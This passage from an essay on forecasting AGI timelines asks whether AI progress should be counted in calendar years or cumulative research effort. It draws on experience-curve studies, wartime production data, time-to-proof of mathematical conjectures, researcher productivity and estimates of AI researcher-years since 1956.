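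One answer is that AGI has become an engineering problem. On this view, researchers already have the central idea, training large neural networks on a great deal of data, and what remains is to add computing power, better data and many incremental improvements. Building data centres is then comparable to building the plants at Oak Ridge. A forecaster who believes this should expect a surge of money and people to bring AGI considerably closer, and so count effort instead of years, allowing for some crowding and for training runs that must follow one another. AI also meets some of Nelson's conditions for parallel approaches, since the advance is large and small trial systems cost little compared with the biggest ones. It meets them less well if only full-size systems show whether an idea works.

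The other answer is that a principle is still missing, as it was in 1982. We know general intelligence is possible because humans have it, just as we know fusion is possible because it powers the Sun, but that knowledge isn't enough to engineer either one. AGI researchers also have no list of candidate approaches that almost certainly includes the right one. On this view, much of the extra money will go into the favoured approach, and how soon someone finds the missing idea will depend only weakly on the size of the field. Calendar years would then be a better measure of the search for that idea.

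AGI may well need both a missing idea and a long period of engineering. Suppose the idea will take ten years to find however many people look for it, and the engineering that follows would take twenty years at the present headcount. At λ = 0.4, a permanent tenfold increase in staff would cut the engineering to eight years and the total from thirty years to eighteen. If no idea were missing, the same increase would cut the total from twenty years to eight. Someone who knew which case applied could choose how to count attempts with some confidence, but the Fifth Generation project shows that even the people running a program can be wrong about which case applies.

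## Whether time or cumulative effort predicts technology better

Nobody knows how long crash programs would have taken to reach their goals at a normal pace, but many ordinary technologies have yearly records of cost and output. Researchers have used these records to test whether time or cumulative effort predicts progress better, measuring progress by falling costs and effort by the total number of units produced.

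### Moore's law and the experience curve

Moore's law is about transistors, but its generalised form applies to any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

y = Be^(−mt)

Here y is the cost of one unit after t years, B is the starting cost, and m is the yearly rate of decline. The rule does not include the amount produced, so it corresponds to counting calendar years.

The rival rule comes from Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft costs in 1936 and later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War. He found that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which is the total number of units made so far. Economists call this pattern Wright's law or the experience curve. With x for cumulative production and C for a constant, it reads

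y = Cx^(−w)

Each doubling of x, the cumulative number of units produced, multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The aircraft Wright studied became about 20% cheaper with each doubling, which makes w about 0.32. This rule corresponds to log effort, with units produced in place of researcher-years.

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that the two rules coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially. If x = Ae^(gt), where g is the growth rate, then t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting this into the first rule gives

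y = (a constant) × x^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every five years and the cost halves every ten. The cost then falls by 6.7% a year, or by 29% with each doubling, and both descriptions fit the record perfectly.

The experience curve and Moore's law give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. If annual production stays flat for the next ten years, the experience curve predicts a 35% fall in cost, while Moore's law still predicts 50%. If annual production instead starts doubling every two and a half years, the experience curve predicts a 66% fall.

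### Forecasts for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with records covering 10 to 39 years each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to the data before a given year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Repeating this for every possible starting year and forecast length produced 37,745 forecast errors.

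| Rule | What the cost depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best |
| Wright with a delay | cumulative production up to the previous year | about as well as Wright |
| Moore | calendar time | slightly worse than Wright, mainly in long forecasts |
| Goddard | production in the current year | worse in short forecasts |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | current and cumulative production | worse in long forecasts |
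| Nordhaus | calendar time and cumulative production | large, erratic errors, so dropped from the final comparison |

Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's, and the statistical test for long forecasts was on the borderline of rejecting Moore's law in favour of Wright's. Ten-year forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 under all five rules in the final comparison, and twenty-year forecasts by a factor of roughly 2.6 to 3.4, depending on the rule. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules.

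Sahal's result explains the near tie, because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology and the measured values of w were close to m/g.

Even this small advantage for Wright's law may be overstated. The hindcasts used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Falling costs can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. In simulations by the economist Peter Thompson, cost depended on time and random shocks but not on experience, yet the usual statistical method still produced an apparent effect of experience.

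Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with a different statistical model and 51 products and technologies, and again the two rules performed similarly. They also proved that if cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the expected errors of the two rules are identical, even when costs fluctuate at random. The experience curve can do better than Moore's law only if cumulative production grows unevenly, which it rarely does because it changes much more smoothly than annual production.

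Other studies conflict. According to Lafond and colleagues, Alberth found in 2008 that experience curves forecast far better than a time trend. In 2016, however, Magee and co-authors found that costs fell exponentially even for technologies whose annual number of patents was not growing exponentially. This result is more relevant to AI, because patents are closer to research than units of production are. It favours calendar time, since costs should have fallen more and more slowly if progress depended on doublings of effort. But patents are a poor measure of effort, and one such result can't settle the question when most records fit both rules.

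A 2023 study, *Technological knowledge progress*, tested the same rules on 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017. Technological knowledge grew with time, as Moore's law implies, but greater cumulative output appeared to slow that growth. The evidence was mixed overall, and results for whole economies are weak evidence of how a single technology develops.

### Random changes in cost

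Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost falls by the same amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the cost in every later year. If the shocks are independent of one another, the average squared error of a forecast is

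K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In this formula, K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ in the brackets arises because future shocks accumulate. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which grows with each year of the forecast but shrinks with more data.

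Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. In their data, the size of the shocks, K, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If costs fall by about 10% a year, K is about 0.1, and a ten-year forecast based on twenty years of data is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a technology that improves about as fast as transistors did, at a rate of 0.5 a year, K is 0.4 and the factor is about 5. Real errors are somewhat larger, because one good year tends to follow another.

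These errors make it hard to choose between the rules from a single technology's record. If production stopped growing in the earlier example, the two forecasts of the cost ten years later would differ by a factor of 1.3, which is smaller than the typical error of either. The choice may be even harder for AI software if it improves quickly and its shocks are correspondingly large.

The tests also leave out technologies that failed to improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. One of these was nuclear electricity. It became two or three times as expensive while solar modules became over 2,000 times cheaper, so neither time nor building more plants guarantees progress.

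### American production in the Second World War

War production is a much better test because output surged and then fell. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered according to military need, with little regard to price. Falling costs therefore did little to increase demand.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this period to separate experience from time. They divided each change in cost into two parts:

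change in ln(cost) = −a − b × change in ln(cumulative production)

The first part, a, is a fall that happens every month regardless of how much a factory produces. The second depends on how fast the factory's cumulative production is growing. Lafond and co-authors estimated both parts from three sets of records.

| Records | Average fall per month | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the fall due to time |
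|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, from 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Time and experience each account for roughly half of the fall in costs. Products whose cumulative production grew faster also became cheaper faster, which is evidence against a strict calendar rule. The share due to time is evidence against relying only on experience with the product itself.

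The split is not precise. Time and cumulative production were less closely related than in peacetime, but their correlation was still between 0.59 and 0.86. Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how many units manufacturers had made before the war, and other reasonable guesses could raise the share due to time to about 70%. When they allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out the original figure.

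Studies of individual products disagree too. Ford's M-20 armoured car kept getting cheaper to build after monthly output fell sharply in 1944. This is evidence against economies of scale as the main cause, but either time or experience could explain it. At Boeing's Seattle bomber plant, by contrast, productivity stopped growing when production slowed. A later study of Liberty cargo ships found that new equipment explained most of the gains that earlier researchers had credited to experience.

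A time trend in these results can reflect effort that nobody measured, so it is weak evidence that serial constraints made people wait. In the wartime labour records, hours fell by about 2.2% a month, or 23% a year, from the time trend alone, while American cars in Farmer and Lafond's data got cheaper by only about 8% a year. The wartime trend probably includes new machinery, government research and lessons from other factories, all of which took effort. *Learning by necessity* found that wartime demand raised productivity most in plants that were already working close to capacity, where managers had to find better methods.

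If time and log effort also counted equally in research, a year with ten times the normal headcount would count as 3.8 normal years in the field whose headcount doubles every five years. This is the average of 1, the count by calendar time, and 6.6, the count by log effort with no crowding.

But production differs from research. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright studied better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, not new designs. Most wartime factories also mass-produced designs that changed little. Researchers have to move on to a new problem once they solve one, so they don't get a factory worker's practice at repeating the same task. Cotton-Barratt connects production to research by assuming that the effort put into learning is proportional to production. That assumption fails before a product reaches the market. Funk and Magee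 found that technologies can improve a great deal with almost no commercial production, so research must have produced most of the improvement.

### How long mathematical conjectures wait for a proof

A falling cost also differs from a first success, because a solar module that is 10% cheaper is useful straight away, whereas AGI either exists or does not. The cost rules would help predict when AGI will arrive only if we knew what level of performance or cost it required. Mathematical conjectures are closer to AGI in this respect, because at any date a conjecture is either proved or unproved.

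The time between the posing of a conjecture and its proof varies widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The Adams conjecture took 8 years to prove, from 1963 to 1971, and the Heawood conjecture took 78, from 1890 to 1968.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied how long conjectures take to be settled. They could date 144 of the roughly 160 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were still open. The simplest model that fitted the data gave each open conjecture a 1% chance of being solved each year, which implies an average wait of 100 years. Davidson's estimate for mathematical conjectures was lower, about 1 in 170 (0.6%) a year.

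Leaving out the open conjectures would greatly overstate the chance of a solution. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist* used only 18 solved problems. Growth in the number of conjectures makes this bias worse. Hisano and Sornette found that the number grew by about 2% a year, so most conjectures are fairly recent, and a recent conjecture can be among the solved ones only if it was solved quickly. If the number grows by 2% a year and each conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, the solved ones will have waited 33 years on average, not 100. An estimate based only on them would put the annual chance at 3%.

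The same two rates imply one solved conjecture for every two open ones, which is close to the 42 solved and 80 open in Hisano and Sornette's sample after they removed waits of under 20 years. This agreement is not an independent check, because they chose the 1% rate partly to match that ratio.

They removed the short waits because the list seemed to be missing many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades. A conjecture usually becomes famous by resisting proof or by mattering greatly to mathematics, so mathematicians probably settle more than 1% of ordinary ones a year.

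The 144 conjectures are also too few to show whether a conjecture's chance of being solved declines as it ages. Several other distributions fitted about as well as the constant 1% rate. One of them, a lognormal, also gives a 55-year-old conjecture about a 1% chance of being solved in the next year, but gives a 300-year-old one only about 0.5%. How much past failure should lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI depends on which distribution is right.

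Hisano and Sornette applied their rate to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They gave it a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. They say this figure allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but it equals the chance that a conjecture posed in 1971 would be solved within 53 years at a constant 1% a year. By 2012, the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and at the same rate it had only an 11% chance of being solved in the remaining 12. Nobody had solved it by the end of 2024.

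The constant rate may be consistent with counting researcher-years as well as calendar years, even though the number of mathematicians grew throughout the period. Hisano and Sornette had no direct count of mathematicians, so they used world population, which grew by about 1.8% a year, while the number of conjectures grew slightly faster, at about 2%. If both figures are right, the number of mathematicians per conjecture hardly changed, so each conjecture would keep the same annual chance of a solution even if every researcher-year counted equally.

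Hisano and Sornette acknowledge that world population probably understates the growth in the number of mathematicians. If that number grew by 4% a year, each conjecture received about 2% more attention every year, yet its chance of being solved stayed the same. That would suggest either that extra mathematicians made little difference or that the remaining conjectures were getting harder. The study has no count of the mathematicians working on each conjecture, though one could help to settle the matter.

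AGI differs from the conjectures because it is a single goal for a fast-growing field. New conjectures gave the extra mathematicians other problems to work on, but the number of AI researchers for this one goal has grown as fast as the field. Applying the 1% rate to AGI therefore means assuming that the extra researchers make no difference, or that their work gets harder just fast enough to offset their growing numbers.

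## When researchers differ greatly in productivity

A few scientists produce many times as much as their colleagues, but a plain count of researcher-years counts them all equally. A field that doubles its staff may therefore gain much less than twice the research, or more than twice. One remedy is to count effective researcher-years, in which a year's work by someone three times as productive as the average counts as three.

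### How unequal scientific output is

Alfred Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, counted the contributions of chemists and physicists. The number of people with n contributions was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 scientists with one contribution, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. Under this rule, 61% of scientists contribute only once.

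Lotka took the chemists from an index of papers, but the physicists from a historical table that listed only discoveries its compiler considered outstanding. The exponents were similar (1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists), so people who publish many trivial papers do not fully explain the inequality.

Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) object that Lotka left out the most prolific authors when he fitted his law, and that he drew a straight line through a logarithmic plot, which statisticians now consider an unreliable method. The law therefore describes ordinary authors better than it describes the most prolific ones.

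In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors, so 100 authors out of 10,000 would write half. Paul Nicholls tested this in 1988 on many sets of publication data and found that the top group usually wrote much less than half. Price's rule also does not follow from Lotka's law. If 10,000 authors follow Lotka's inverse-square law and nobody writes more than 100 papers, the top 100 write about 19% of the total. For the top 100 to write half, some of them would need thousands of papers each.

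One of the two main explanations for the inequality is that the abilities needed for research multiply together. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, found in 1957 that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. He suggested that a scientist has to do several things well to publish a paper, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. Under this explanation, someone who is 50% better at each of eight tasks would publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. Multiplying many independent factors gives a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

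The other explanation is cumulative advantage, in which each success makes the next one more likely. A scientist with one good paper gets a better job and more students, and so writes more good papers. Price showed in 1976 that such a process can produce an inverse-square law like Lotka's, even if everyone starts equally able. A growing field may run short of able people if Shockley is right, but if cumulative advantage explains most of the inequality, later recruits may be as able as the early ones and only less established.

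### When scientists do their best work

Most papers have little influence, so a forecaster may care more about when important papers appear than about how many papers there are. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra et al., 2016) measured importance by citations over ten years and found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. If someone writes fifty papers, there is a 20% chance that the most cited is among the first ten.

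In their model, a paper's citations are the product of luck, which varies from paper to paper, and a personal factor called Q, which stays the same throughout a career. A researcher's papers thus resemble a run of trials with a constant chance of success, but the chance differs between researchers. A field's prospects then depend on how many papers its researchers write and how many of those researchers have a high Q.

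However, Weinberg (2020), in *Publish or Perish*, a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, reports that research quality declines steadily over a career. The decline is easy to miss because the most able researchers keep publishing for longest. Sinatra and co-authors studied people with long careers, so they may have missed those who left after their work got worse. If quality does fall with age, a fast-growing field has an advantage, since most of its researchers are young.

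Counting a researcher's own papers also misses what the researcher contributes to other people's work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. If a star had 40 collaborators, their combined loss would equal the whole output of two or three of them.

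But stars can also hold a field back. In a 2019 study, Azoulay and other colleagues found that after a star died, scientists who had never worked with the star published more in the field, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Measuring only the loss to collaborators therefore overstates the loss to the field.

### If the ablest people join first

Suppose a field's first 1,000 researchers each produce one unit of research a year, and the next 1,000 each produce half a unit. Headcount doubles, but effective effort rises by only 50%. An economist who measures effort by headcount will conclude that research has become harder, even though ideas are no harder to find.

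Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average ability of researchers in the United States fell as their numbers grew. Researchers rose from 0.6% of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, those who joined them must have lowered the average.

Nobody measures research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. As the number of researchers grew, their earnings became more unequal, which one would expect if less able people were joining. Among individual graduates followed from 2013 to 2015, those who left research had earned about 6% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin of leaving were less able than average.

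Their model puts the fall in researchers' average ability at 49% between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of it comes from the expansion of college education, as graduates went from about 10% of workers to 37%. The effect on φ, the returns to past research, is large:

- In this calculation, the number of researchers grew by about 2.6% a year.
- Average ability fell by about 1.2% a year, so effective research effort grew by only 1.4% a year.
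- If technology improved by 1.5% a year, φ is −0.72 when everyone counts equally and 0.07 after the correction.

Falling ability thus explains about 45% of the measured fall in research productivity. However, Ekerdt and Wu report that the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, or 3.2% a year. At that rate, falling ability would explain about 38%, and both values of φ would be about 0.4 lower. In a later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall in ability slightly higher, at 53% between 1960 and 2021. They also report that, after adjusting for patent year, American inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s.

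This effect resembles a λ below 1, where researchers get in each other's way, but it would end sooner because it depends on the share of the workforce doing research. If that share stopped rising while the population kept growing, average ability would stop falling, but crowding would keep getting worse.

The argument's weakest point is that Ekerdt and Wu attribute the entire rise in earnings inequality among researchers and other graduates to self-selection, when earnings can also become more unequal because employers start paying more for the same differences in ability. The model also implies much more inequality among researchers in 1960 than the data show, which Ekerdt and Wu think may be partly because surveys miss the highest earners. In its favour, the model's estimate of how much the declining ability of graduates reduced their wage advantage is close to one that other economists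 had made independently. The patent figures are less helpful, since later inventors may get fewer citations because they are inexperienced or have more to learn before they can contribute.

If the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year but ability fell only half as fast as they estimate, φ would be about −0.3. Even their full correction does not bring φ near 1, because that would require average ability to have fallen by about 83%, enough to cancel the whole 6-fold rise in headcount. Correcting for self-selection therefore makes diminishing returns look milder, but it does not justify counting researcher-years equally.

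It is also unclear whether the same thing happened in AI. A field can expand by attracting able people from physics or mathematics, and if pay and prestige rise, later recruits may be better than earlier ones. The expansion of college education is weak evidence about which of these effects was stronger.

### If newcomers are as able as everyone else

If newcomers come from the same distribution of ability as existing researchers, average ability stays the same and total output rises in proportion to headcount. But the best researcher in a large field will probably be better than the best in a small one.

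Suppose the chance that a researcher's productivity exceeds x is x^(−a), where the least productive researcher has a productivity of 1. This is a Pareto distribution, and the tail index a measures inequality, with lower values meaning greater inequality. Among N researchers, the expected number above x is N × x^(−a). This equals one when

x = N^(1/a)

so the best of N researchers has a productivity of roughly N^(1/a). At a = 2, the best of 100 researchers has a productivity of about 10, and the best of 10,000 has about 100. A hundredfold increase in headcount makes the best researcher ten times as good.

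The result depends on the far end of the distribution, where data are scarcest. At a = 3, the same expansion makes the best researcher only 4.6 times as good. With a lognormal distribution of the kind Shockley proposed, the factor is about 4 if the standard deviation of log productivity is 1. Lotka's inverse-square law gives the number of people with exactly n contributions, so the number with at least n falls only as 1/n. That would correspond to a = 1, and the best researcher would improve in proportion to headcount. This is implausible over a wide range, because a person can write only so many papers in a lifetime.

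Adding researcher-years raises the expected ability of the best researcher only if it brings in new people. Ten years of work by one person is ten researcher-years, but only one draw from the distribution of ability.

### If only a few people make the breakthroughs

If AGI depends on a few exceptional researchers, a forecaster should count only their work. The table applies this to the field whose headcount doubles every five years for sixty years, assuming that research does not get harder and that adding researchers does not make each one less productive.

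| Whose work counts | Share of trials in the last decade |
|---|---|
| all researchers, with constant average ability | 75% |
| all researchers, with average ability halving every 20 years | 65% |
| the best researcher at any time, with a = 2 | 51% |
| the best researcher at any time, with a = 3 | 39% |
| a fixed number of people whose ability never changes | 17% |

The last row is the calendar count, which is hard to defend on these grounds because a larger field should also have better researchers at the top. At a = 2, the best hundred researchers improve as fast as the best one as the field grows, so the last decade's share would still be about half.

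If research gets harder and φ is below 1, the first four rows all give 17%, because effective effort grows steadily in each. For a fixed group, each year's work would instead be an ever smaller percentage of the total. If the group inherited research worth seven years of its own work, the last ten years would contain only about 7% of the trials.

This approach is hard to apply to AGI because we cannot say whose work will be essential until someone builds it. Choosing today's most famous researchers means relying on their past success, which may have come from methods that do not lead to AGI. Exceptional researchers also need engineers, students and computers, so their output depends partly on the size of the field around them.

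### Ways of weighting researchers

Wages are the easiest weights to obtain. If an employer pays one researcher twice as much as another, the first counts as two researchers. But pay varies much less between researchers than output does. Shockley found that a researcher had to produce 30% to 50% more to earn 10% more. If this held across the whole range, someone who produced ten times as much would earn only about twice as much.

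Wages are also misleading over time. When companies compete for a limited number of specialists, salaries rise without anyone becoming more productive, and weighting by pay would count the increase as extra research. Dividing total spending by researchers' average pay, which is similar to the correction Bloom and colleagues used, removes these increases but also removes changes in ability. As Ekerdt and Wu show, lower average ability reduces average pay in the same proportion, so the calculation just gives the headcount.

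Citations are closer to what a forecaster wants to measure, since they reflect a work's influence. However, through cumulative advantage, a well-known scientist can receive more citations than an unknown one for work of the same quality. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, which makes new researchers look worse. A growing field also produces more papers that cite earlier ones, so citations per paper can rise even if quality does not.

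A third option is to count only the staff of leading laboratories. This excludes people who publish little of importance, but it also partly measures the laboratory's effect on its staff. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* (2026) compares people who applied to MIT's economics PhD program, using the admissions committee's rankings to control for differences in ability. Graduates of the top eight schools produced 60% to 75% more impact-adjusted publications than comparable graduates of other American schools. This suggests that a researcher who moves to a leading laboratory may become more productive without becoming more able. The list of leading laboratories also changes over time, so one drawn up today would leave out institutions that mattered decades ago.

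### When differences in quality cancel out

Counting by log effort avoids some of these problems. If the average researcher-year has a constant quality q, effective research is q times the total R. As research goes from R₁ to R₂, the increase in log effort is

ln(qR₂) − ln(qR₁) = ln R₂ − ln R₁

so q disappears. It makes no difference whether the average researcher is brilliant or mediocre, or how unequal researchers are, provided that the average stays the same.

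A change in researchers' average productivity changes the number of doublings. Suppose a field goes from 100,000 researcher-years to 200,000. If the new researcher-years are half as productive as the old ones, the effective total rises to only 150,000, which is 0.58 of a doubling. If they are one and a half times as productive, it rises to 250,000, or 1.32 doublings.

The effect of a steady decline in average quality on a forecast depends on whether other fields had the same decline. If quality fell by 1.2% a year in AI but not in an ordinary field, Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 would drop to 7.4%. If it fell at that rate in both, the estimate would rise to 9.0%, because the decline cancels a larger share of the ordinary field's slower growth. If it fell only in the ordinary field, the estimate would be 9.6%. Uncertainty about how fast AI research has grown makes a larger difference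 to the estimate.

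## How much research AI has had since 1956

Davidson needs the growth rate of AI research to count attempts by log effort, but he found no source that reports it directly. A forecaster who counts researcher-years also needs the total amount of research. Forecasters have to estimate both from counts of papers, authors and conference attendees, which cover different years and measure different things.

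### Ten people for two months

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people to study AI for two months, or about 1.7 researcher-years. Davidson's calculations start from ten researchers in 1956, as if all ten had worked on AI for the whole year.

Ten is still probably too low for the whole world. McCarthy and colleagues covered seven topics in their proposal. For artificial neural networks alone, they named nine people who had already worked on the problem, including only two of the four who wrote the proposal. The true figure for 1956 could be fifty or a hundred.

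### The growth rates Davidson collected

In 2021 Davidson listed the following evidence on how fast the field had grown. The data on all AI publications come from the OECD, and the figure of 200,000 researchers comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent.

| Evidence | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Attendance at the largest conferences, 2011–2018 | 21% |
| 200,000 researchers in 2017, from ten in 1956 | 17% |
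| 22,400 published authors in 2019, from ten in 1956 | 13% |
| Peer-reviewed papers over 20 years | 11.4% |
| All AI publications, 1980–2019 | 9% |
| All AI publications, the last ten of those years | 3% |
| Bounds proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord | 3–12% |

Conference attendance is the least reliable of these. Tech Brew (2019) reported that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, expected eight times as many people in 2019 as in 2012, or growth of about 35% a year. Many of the newcomers were probably recruiters or curious researchers from other fields.

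Davidson prefers the 11.4% for peer-reviewed papers, which comes from the 2019 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of statistics. But *HAI Institute’s latest AI Index Report covers 3 times as many data sets*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says that the same edition shows growth of "more than 300%" between 1998 and 2018. If that means slightly more than fourfold, papers grew by about 7% a year, whereas 11.4% a year would have multiplied them almost ninefold. The 11.4% may be an average of yearly growth rates, which overstates long-run growth when the rates vary. For example, a field that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 20% the next has an average rate of 15%, but it has grown by only 9.5% a year.

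The figure of 22,400 authors comes from a report by the Canadian company Element AI. According to VentureBeat (2019), these authors published at top conferences in 2018, not 2019, and their number was up 19% on 2017 and 36% on 2015, an average of 11% a year since 2015. VentureBeat also reports that the number of people on LinkedIn who described themselves as AI professionals rose by 66% in a year, which probably reflects changes in job titles more than growth in research.

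The number of researchers also depends heavily on who is counted. About 4,000 of the 22,400 did research with a notable impact, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*. An earlier Element AI search, described in BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI*, found only about 5,400 publishing experts. But TechHQ's *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* notes that the 22,400 may leave out independent researchers and people in private laboratories and think tanks.

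### Newer counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 102,000 English-language AI publications in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. That is average growth of 8.8% a year, though growth in the last year was slower, at 6.3%. *The state of global AI research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, which requires faster growth of at least 15% a year.

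Growth in attendance at NeurIPS has slowed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) gives an expected attendance of 13,500 for 2019, and the 2026 edition gives 26,380 for 2025, which implies growth of about 12% a year. The 16 conferences that the AI Index tracks had 101,120 attendees in 2025. That total counts some people more than once, and online attendance is hard to measure.

The 2026 edition also includes a count of people by the data company Zeki, which looks for anyone outside China with visible AI output, such as papers, datasets or new models. Zeki found 220,520 such authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. The 21 countries that Stanford HAI lists have about 523,000 in total, and the education figures for each country imply that about 194,000 of them have a doctorate. If China's share of AI researchers equals its share of AI publications with a known country (29%),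 the worldwide total is about 740,000.

The growth of the leading AI companies is harder to measure. The headcounts that Whitfill and Wu took from the data company PitchBook include staff who do no research, so hiring salespeople would look like an increase in research. The figures start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, so part of any increase in the combined total may come from researchers changing employers. Spending figures don't solve the problem either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the share of laboratories' research budgets that goes to people among the biggest unknowns.

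### Adding up the researcher-years

If headcount grows at a constant rate g, the total number of researcher-years is

total = (last year's headcount × (1 + g) − first year's headcount) / g

With Davidson's figures of ten researchers in 1956 and 13% growth, the calculation goes as follows:

- Headcount in 2019 is 10 × 1.13⁶³, or about 22,000.
- The total from 1956 to 2019 is (22,000 × 1.13 − 10)/0.13, or about 190,000 researcher-years.
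- The last ten of those years contain about 71% of the total.

To count doublings, we also need to know how much research was done before 1956. Steady growth of 13% a year implies 10/0.13, or 77 researcher-years. On that assumption, cumulative research doubled 11.3 times between the start of 1956 and the end of 2019, and 1.8 of those doublings (16%) came in the last ten years.

Moving the 22,400 authors to 2018, the correct year, makes little difference. The growth rate rises to 13.2%, and the total reaches about 190,000 one year earlier.

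### Three estimates to the end of 2026

The low estimate includes only authors whose work had a notable impact, and assumes their number grew 6.3% a year after 2018, the latest growth rate for AI papers. The central estimate includes everyone who published at a top conference, and assumes growth of 10% a year from 2018, between the 8.8% for papers and the 12% for NeurIPS attendance. The high estimate starts from Tencent's 200,000 and uses a single growth rate for the whole period. This gives 733,000 researchers in 2025, close to the 740,000 based on Zeki's count.

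| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 1956 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Researchers at a later date | 4,000 in 2018 | 22,400 in 2018 | 200,000 in 2017 |
| Yearly growth up to that date | 10.1% | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| Yearly growth afterwards | 6.3% | 10% | 17.6% |
| Researchers in 2026 | 6,500 | 48,000 | 860,000 |
| Researcher-years, 1956–2026 | 86,000 | 470,000 | 5.8 million |
| Share of researcher-years in the last ten years | 58% | 68% | 80% |
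| Doublings since the start of 1956 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
| Share of doublings in the last ten years | 13% | 13% | 14% |

The high estimate of raw effort is 67 times the low one but has only 1.7 times as many doublings. The last ten years' share of the doublings is almost the same in all three columns, and close to their share of the time since 1956 (14%). A forecaster who counts by log effort can therefore be very unsure how many AI researchers there are and still know fairly well how the trials are spread over history. In the central estimate, about 60% of all the research has taken place since the end of 2018.

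All three estimates are rough. The central estimate treats every author as a full-time researcher, although many are students or people who also teach. It also leaves out anyone who did not publish at a top conference that year. Zeki's count of people with doctorates is more than four times the central headcount for 2025, even though it excludes China, so the central estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The high estimate certainly overstates the effort, because it counts someone who has uploaded one dataset the same as someone who works on AI all year.

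MIRI argues that funding, computing power and quality-adjusted researcher-years are all more relevant to AI progress than calendar years. The low estimate adjusts for quality only crudely, by leaving out most researchers. All three estimates count only people, not the AI agents that now do some of the research.

### Which work and which years to include

Any factor that is the same in every year, such as the average quality of researchers, cancels out of log effort. Changes to the estimates for the early years mainly affect log effort, because so little research took place then. The table shows how several such changes, made one at a time, affect the central estimate.

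| Change to the central estimate | Researcher-years to 2026 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| none | 473,000 | 12.6 |
| 100 researchers in 1956 instead of 10 | 549,000 | 9.0 |
| only 13% of AI research counts, in every year | 63,000 | 12.6 |
| the share that counts falls from 50% in 1956 to 10% in 2026 | 58,000 | 10.3 |
| headcount halves during two downturns | 470,000 | 12.6 |
| the count starts in 1943 | 473,000 | 14.9 |
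| the count starts in 2000 | 455,000 | 4.7 |
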